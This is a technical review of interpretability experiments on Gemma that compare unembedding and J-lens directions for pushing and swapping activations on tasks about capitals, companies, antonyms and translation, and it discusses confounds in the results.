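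Gurnee and colleagues used a slightly different swap in Claude, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It exchanges the activation's coordinates along the two directions and accounts for any overlap between them. Suppose an activation contains 1 unit of *France* and 0.5 of *Japan*, and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. The Claude swap leaves 0.5 of *France* and 1 of *Japan*. The Gemma swap uses the dot product with *France*, which is 1.3 because of the overlap, so even at strength 1 it leaves −0.3 of *France* and 1.8 of *Japan*. If an activation contains equal amounts of the two words, the Claude swap does nothing, while the Gemma swap still adds the new word. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

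### Pushing the last token

The experiments cover four tasks: naming a country's capital, naming the company that makes a product, giving an antonym, and translating an English word into French. Zahedi and colleagues edited one activation at a time and repeated the edit at every layer. A push succeeded if the target word, the answer to some other item, became the model's top prediction. The table shows the first layer, out of 34, from which at least 90% of pushes succeeded.

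| Task | Unembedding direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Countries to capitals | 7 | 28 |
| Products to companies | 6 | 30 |
| Antonyms | 7 | 22 |
| English to French | 8 | 27 |

The unembedding push worked best at a layer between 7 and 9, depending on the task. At that layer it succeeded on every item, while the J-lens push succeeded on at most 7%. Pushes along random directions never succeeded on more than 4% of items at any layer, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

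Writing a word's unembedding direction into the last token's activation therefore works after about a fifth of the layers, whether or not the model uses that direction there.

### Swapping the country

For swaps, the J-lens direction did better than the unembedding direction on the two factual tasks. The J-lens column gives its success rate at its best layer (20 for capitals and 21 for companies), and the unembedding column gives the success rate at the same layer.

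| Task | J-lens swap | Unembedding swap | Random edit | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries to capitals | 73% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Products to companies | 45% | 16% | 1% | 95% |

The random edits changed the activation by the same amount as the J-lens swaps. For the last column, Zahedi and colleagues ran the prompt with *Japan* in place of *France* and copied the whole activation at *Japan* over the one at *France*. This estimates the most that any edit to that single activation could achieve. On a separate set of 20 pairs, the J-lens swap reached 79% of the copy's success rate at the same layer for capitals and 62% for companies.

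The comparison favours the J-lens swap because it uses the layers where that swap works best. But this choice didn't inflate the swap's success rate much. Picking the best layer on a random half of the pairs and scoring the other half changed the rates by at most 5 percentage points.

Every swap stopped working after layer 21 or 22. At around that depth, attention has already passed information about the country to later tokens, a step Zahedi and colleagues call the *handoff*. When they instead replaced the whole activation at *Russia* with one from a prompt about Japan, the model answered *Tokyo* up to layer 21 and *Moscow* from layer 22. Since even an activation taken from a Japan prompt has no effect after the handoff, the failure of late swaps isn't evidence against the directions. Changing the answer after that point requires editing the activations at later tokens.

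### Direct and indirect paths

The model outputs its answer at the last token's position, so a push to the activation there can affect the answer directly. Even if the later layers did nothing with it, a push of length $\lVert h\rVert$ along $u_{\text{Tokyo}}$ would raise the score of *Tokyo* by $\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{Tokyo}}\rVert$ before the final normalisation. A J-lens push of the same length has a direct effect only $\rho$ times as large, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the J-lens direction and $u_{\text{Tokyo}}$.

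Averaged over the 203 target words, that cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. The J-lens push therefore produces only about 6% of the direct effect at layer 8 and about half by layer 27, which is roughly where it begins to work reliably on most of the tasks.

The J-lens direction fails at the last token, probably because the average Jacobian mostly measures effects on later positions, and here only the very next word counts. The direction is also supposed to be the best one for a small edit, but a dose of 1 isn't small.

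A swap at *France* can change the capital the model names only through what attention carries from *France* to later tokens. The J-lens direction is well suited to changing a premise because it emphasizes effects on later positions, which also makes it poor for setting the next word.

Zahedi and colleagues give much the same explanation. They write that the unembedding direction "rides the residual connections to the output almost unchanged", while the J-lens direction represents what the later layers usually turn into the word.

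The evidence for the direct path is circumstantial, though. Zahedi and colleagues don't report how much of the pushed vector reaches the final layer, or what happens if the later layers can't respond to it. The success rates would be the same if a later layer detected *Tokyo* and strengthened it. The cosines fit the direct-path explanation well, but a better test would repeat the push with the later layers' outputs held fixed at their unedited values.

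### A push is much larger than a swap

The two experiments also differ greatly in dose. Take an activation of length 10 with a component of 0.2 along the old word, and suppose that the two words' directions are at right angles. A swap at strength 2 removes 0.2 along one direction and adds 0.4 along the other, so it moves the activation by

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.45.$$

A push at strength 1 moves the same activation by 10, or about 22 times as far.

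The J-lens swaps in the factual tasks moved the activation by only 1–5% of its length, whereas every push moved it by 100%. Zahedi and colleagues think this small size is partly why swaps do worse than copying. When a swap failed, the model kept its original answer rather than giving a different wrong one, which also suggests that the edit was too weak.

The difference in dose matters for the comparison between directions because a swap that moves the activation by 3% is much closer to the small edits that the Jacobian approximates well. The unembedding direction might have less of an advantage in the pushes at a lower dose, but the paper reports them only at a dose of 1. The smaller edits that Wu and colleagues made to the last token of the same model almost always failed at layers 10 to 16, so the finding that unembedding pushes work from layers 6 to 8 may not hold for weaker pushes.

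The swaps also show that a small part of an activation can determine the answer. If the two words' directions are at right angles, a strength-2 swap that moves the activation by 1–5% implies that its component along the old word was about 0.4–2.2% of its length. Gemma's activations have 2,560 dimensions, so the component along a random direction would typically be about 2%. The component along the country's J-lens direction therefore doesn't stand out by size, but changing it often changes the answer, while moving the activation the same distance in random directions almost never does.

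### Were the two swaps the same size?

Zahedi and colleagues matched the random edit to the J-lens swap in size, but they don't give the unembedding swap's size or report matching it. The J-lens and unembedding swaps can differ in size because each is proportional to the activation's component along its own version of the old word's direction. For example, if the activation at *France* had a component of 0.2 along the J-lens direction and 0.05 along $u_{\text{France}}$, and the old and new words' directions were at right angles in both cases, the unembedding swap would be a quarter as large.

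The gap between 73% and 2% could therefore reflect a difference in the length of the swaps as well as their direction. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because J-lens directions also did far better than unembedding directions of equal length in the vision-adapter experiment by Lee and colleagues, though that was in a different model. Rescaling each unembedding swap in Gemma to the length of the corresponding J-lens swap would be a simple way to check.

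Unembedding swaps seem to do better in some settings, such as the two-step questions. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state or country at a city's token with a strength of 4, the unembedding direction gave the right new capital in 38% of pairs for U.S. cities and 25% for other cities, compared with 92% and 98% for the J-lens direction. The higher strength may have helped the unembedding direction, but the prompts also changed, so it's unclear how much.

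### Why antonyms and translations failed

On antonyms and translation, swaps with either direction succeeded on at most 7% of pairs, but copying the whole activation worked for 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translation pairs. The word's activation evidently contained the necessary information, but the swaps with either direction didn't change the relevant part of it.

The J-lens readings fit this. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranks the country first or second from layer 1 onward, but at an antonym or translation word's own token, it ranks the word only about 200th at layer 4. Zahedi and colleagues also ranked words by how much their scores rose when they pasted in a new activation at layer 12. For country pairs, the new country was among the top five 65% of the time. For antonyms the new word ranked about 1,100th, and for translations about 2,100th, below tokens used for formatting.

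Across 100 pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word at its own token, the less the swap's change to the activation resembled the change made by pasting (rank correlation of −0.62). Zahedi and colleagues suggest checking before a swap that the J-lens shows the old word at its own token.

They connect the poor readings to the number of meanings a word has. In WordNet, a database of English word senses, *flat* has 24 senses and *decorative* has one. Words with more senses had worse J-lens ranks at layer 4, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 for the two tasks. They argue this happens because the average Jacobian keeps the effects a word has in every context. A country's name has much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of *flat* depends on whether the text is about apartments, tyres or music. In their account, context doesn't settle a word's sense until around layer 16.

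Ostrow and colleagues provide mathematics that makes this more precise. Let $G_c$ be the Jacobian for one context $c$, averaged over later positions. For an input direction $v$, they define *context coherence* as

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c[G_c v]\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}.$$

The coherence is 1 if the direction has the same effect in every context, and 0 if the effects cancel. Suppose an early layer represents *flat* along one direction, its 24 senses are equally common, and each sense changes the top activation by the same amount in a direction orthogonal to the others. The coherence is then $1/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.2, so the average Jacobian would respond to *flat* only about a fifth as strongly as to a word with one sense and an effect of the same size.

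Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. Over a span of 39 layers, most of the average Jacobian had cancelled out, and its top reading matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. But on a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the average Jacobian still carried *Italy* to the end of the span. They conclude that useful long-distance readings depend on a small set of directions that behave consistently across prompts. A country's name seems a good candidate for such a direction, though this example is only one prompt.

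The number of senses may not be the real cause. Common words tend to have more senses, and Zahedi and colleagues don't report a control for frequency. The formula from Ostrow and colleagues also suggests another explanation. The J-lens response to a direction depends on how steady its effect is across later positions, as well as across contexts:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

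where $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect and $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures its steadiness across later positions. A country's name often sets the topic for many tokens to come, while an adjective may matter only for the next noun. The J-lens could therefore favour names over adjectives even if every adjective had a single sense.

The J-lens sometimes finds a word too late for a swap to change the answer. At strength 4, replacing *undue* with *rural* changed the answer from *due* to *urban*, but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the J-lens showed formatting tokens for both words, and by layer 21 the word's information had already reached the later tokens. This was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which a J-lens swap worked. *Comfortable* first entered the J-lens's top five at layer 23, after that transfer, so the swap could not succeed at any layer.

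These cases are also relevant to the open question of whether the J-lens misses content in early layers. *R-Lens* proposes a modified backward pass and reports that it detects some concepts the J-lens misses. Copying works in Gemma, which shows that the early activations contain information about the word. But this information may not lie along one fixed direction, which a better lens would need in order to find it.

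### Changing a premise the model has inferred

In the swap of *France* for *Japan*, the premise is a word in the prompt, but in the two-step questions the model has to work it out, such as *Texas* in "the capital of the state containing Dallas". At the city's token, the J-lens ranks the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. So for many layers, the state can be readable with the J-lens but hard to read along its unembedding direction.

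At the city's token, using the J-lens to swap the state worked about as often as copying the whole activation. In U.S. cases, swapping the state succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 65% for swapping the city, such as *Dallas* for *Oakland*. This is good evidence that later computation depends on the inferred state and not only on the city's name.

The state is also readable at the last token from about layer 23, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of U.S. pairs and 22% of the others. Copying the last token's whole activation started to change the answer only at layer 25, the layer where copying the city's activation stopped having any effect. By then the model seems to have already used the state to find the capital, even though a lens can still read it.

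The questions about cities outside the U.S. are harder to interpret. At the last token, the J-lens showed the capital no later than the country in 77% of them, which would fit a memorised link from the city straight to the capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer in 98% of pairs. Nanda's objection in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, that swapping two countries may also partly swap their capitals, could apply here. Zahedi and colleagues don't report swapping the capitals at the city's token, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

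### One small model and short prompts

The main results come from a single model with 4 billion parameters. Every word is a single token, the prompts are short, each task has one prompt format, and each condition has 25 to 100 items. Longer texts might mention a country several times, so a swap at one token could leave the original premise intact elsewhere.

Zahedi and colleagues also kept only items that the model answers correctly. This probably makes the pushes a harder test, since each one has to override the model's correct answer. It makes the swaps easier, because the model also answers correctly for the replacement. If the model couldn't name Japan's capital, even a perfect swap from *France* to *Japan* wouldn't produce *Tokyo*.

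A small trial on capitals in Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, gave a similar split. Unembedding pushes worked from layer 6 and J-lens pushes from layer 21. But swaps succeeded 90% of the time with J-lens directions and 23% with unembedding directions.
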